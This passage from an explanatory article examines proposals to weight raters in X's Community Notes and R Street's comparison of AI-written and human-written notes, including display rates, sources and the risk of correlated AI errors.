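However, at about the same time, X also relaxed its definition of a helpful note and began to show notes to the general public. A weaker link between viewpoint and rating could also mean that people had become less partisan, which would be an improvement. The data are therefore compatible with conformity but do not establish it.

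Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by their consistency instead of their agreement with the outcome. Their method first fits the core model and measures how far each rater's ratings fall from its predictions. It then fits the model again, weighting each rater by the inverse of their average squared error. Raters who regularly disagree with the majority keep their influence as long as the model can predict their ratings.

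In a test on ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28.0%, but the mean error by only 5.7%. It probably improved many predictions that were already close and reduced large errors much less.

Goyal and colleagues identify a serious problem with weights of this kind, which favor raters whose ratings are easy to predict. A strict partisan's ratings are predictable because the factors explain them, and the ratings of someone who calls every note helpful are predictable because the rater term explains them. If the average squared error is 0.02 for a strict partisan and 0.10 for someone who considers each note carefully, the partisan gets five times the weight. In 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, weights based on consistency were much higher for raters with more extreme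 factors.

Goyal and colleagues suggest weighting raters by how closely their ratings follow the quality of notes, after the model has accounted for leniency and viewpoint. They replace the note term $i_n$ with $\rho_u i_n$, where $\rho_u$ measures this for rater *u*. A person who rates only along party lines should get a low $\rho_u$, even if their ratings are predictable. The resulting weights were moderate, with four fifths of raters between 0.79 and 1.21 times the standard weight.

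On notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings, this method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the core model to reach the same accuracy, which could shorten the delay before a note appears. But "accuracy" here means closeness to the same method's estimate a few days later, so a method that quickly settled on a wrong answer would also score well.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also tested the method on simulated ratings, for which they knew each note's true quality. When 30% of raters ignored quality, the method reduced the error from the core model's 0.194 to 0.143. When every rater responded to quality, it reduced the error only from 0.107 to 0.101. The core model counts all raters equally, so the gain over X's full system could be smaller.

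Neither proposal removes an error that most raters share. The method estimates quality from the same ratings it uses to judge the raters, a circularity also found in the Dawid-Skene method. If most contributors on both sides believe a myth, those who believe it will appear the most sensitive to quality.

### Notes written by AI

In 2025, X began to let automated accounts write notes. Human contributors still rate them, so the AI writers add candidates for display rather than votes. R Street analysed X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026:

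| Measure | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 31,464 | 392,451 |
| Displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Status "not helpful" | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Displayed, as a share of notes with a decision | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Median time to a decision | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

Comparing display rates is somewhat unfair to human writers, because about 18% of their notes argued that a post was *not* misleading, and such notes are not meant for public display. Without those notes, the human rate would be at most about 10.9%, still well below the AI rate. R Street found that AI writers led in every main subject area, including politics (15.8% against 5.7%). Part of their lead may come from choosing posts that are easier to correct.

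All of these figures measure raters' approval rather than accuracy. Raters praised the AI notes for addressing the claim directly and citing good sources, and criticised them for bias or speculation less often than human notes. A neutral tone and several links should help a note win support from both sides, but a note with both can still be wrong. The most common reason raters gave for rejecting an AI note was that the post did not need one. Some of the rejected notes were accurate but had treated a joke as a factual claim.

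The AI accounts clearly increased the number of notes. Their monthly output rose from 93 in September to 8,109 in February, while human output stayed between about 54,000 and 70,000, so they do not seem to have displaced human writers. But the number of active raters has not been growing, so their attention is spread over more notes.

AI writers also changed the mix of notes. They marked 39% of their target posts as containing manipulated media, while human writers marked 13%. They often cited news agencies and fact-checking sites such as Reuters, AP and Snopes. Human writers' most common sources included X itself and a service that detects cryptocurrency scams. All the AI notes called the post misleading. R Street attributes this to a technical restriction, but X's developer page lists "not misleading" as an option, so the restriction may have changed or the operators may have chosen not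 to use the option.

This variety comes from only 24 AI accounts, seven of which wrote more than 2,000 notes each, together at least 44% of the AI total. X has not disclosed who runs the accounts or which models they use. If several rely on the same model or search tool, they could repeat one mistake across thousands of notes. Raters with different politics would catch a partisan slant more easily than a plausible factual error that neither side recognised.
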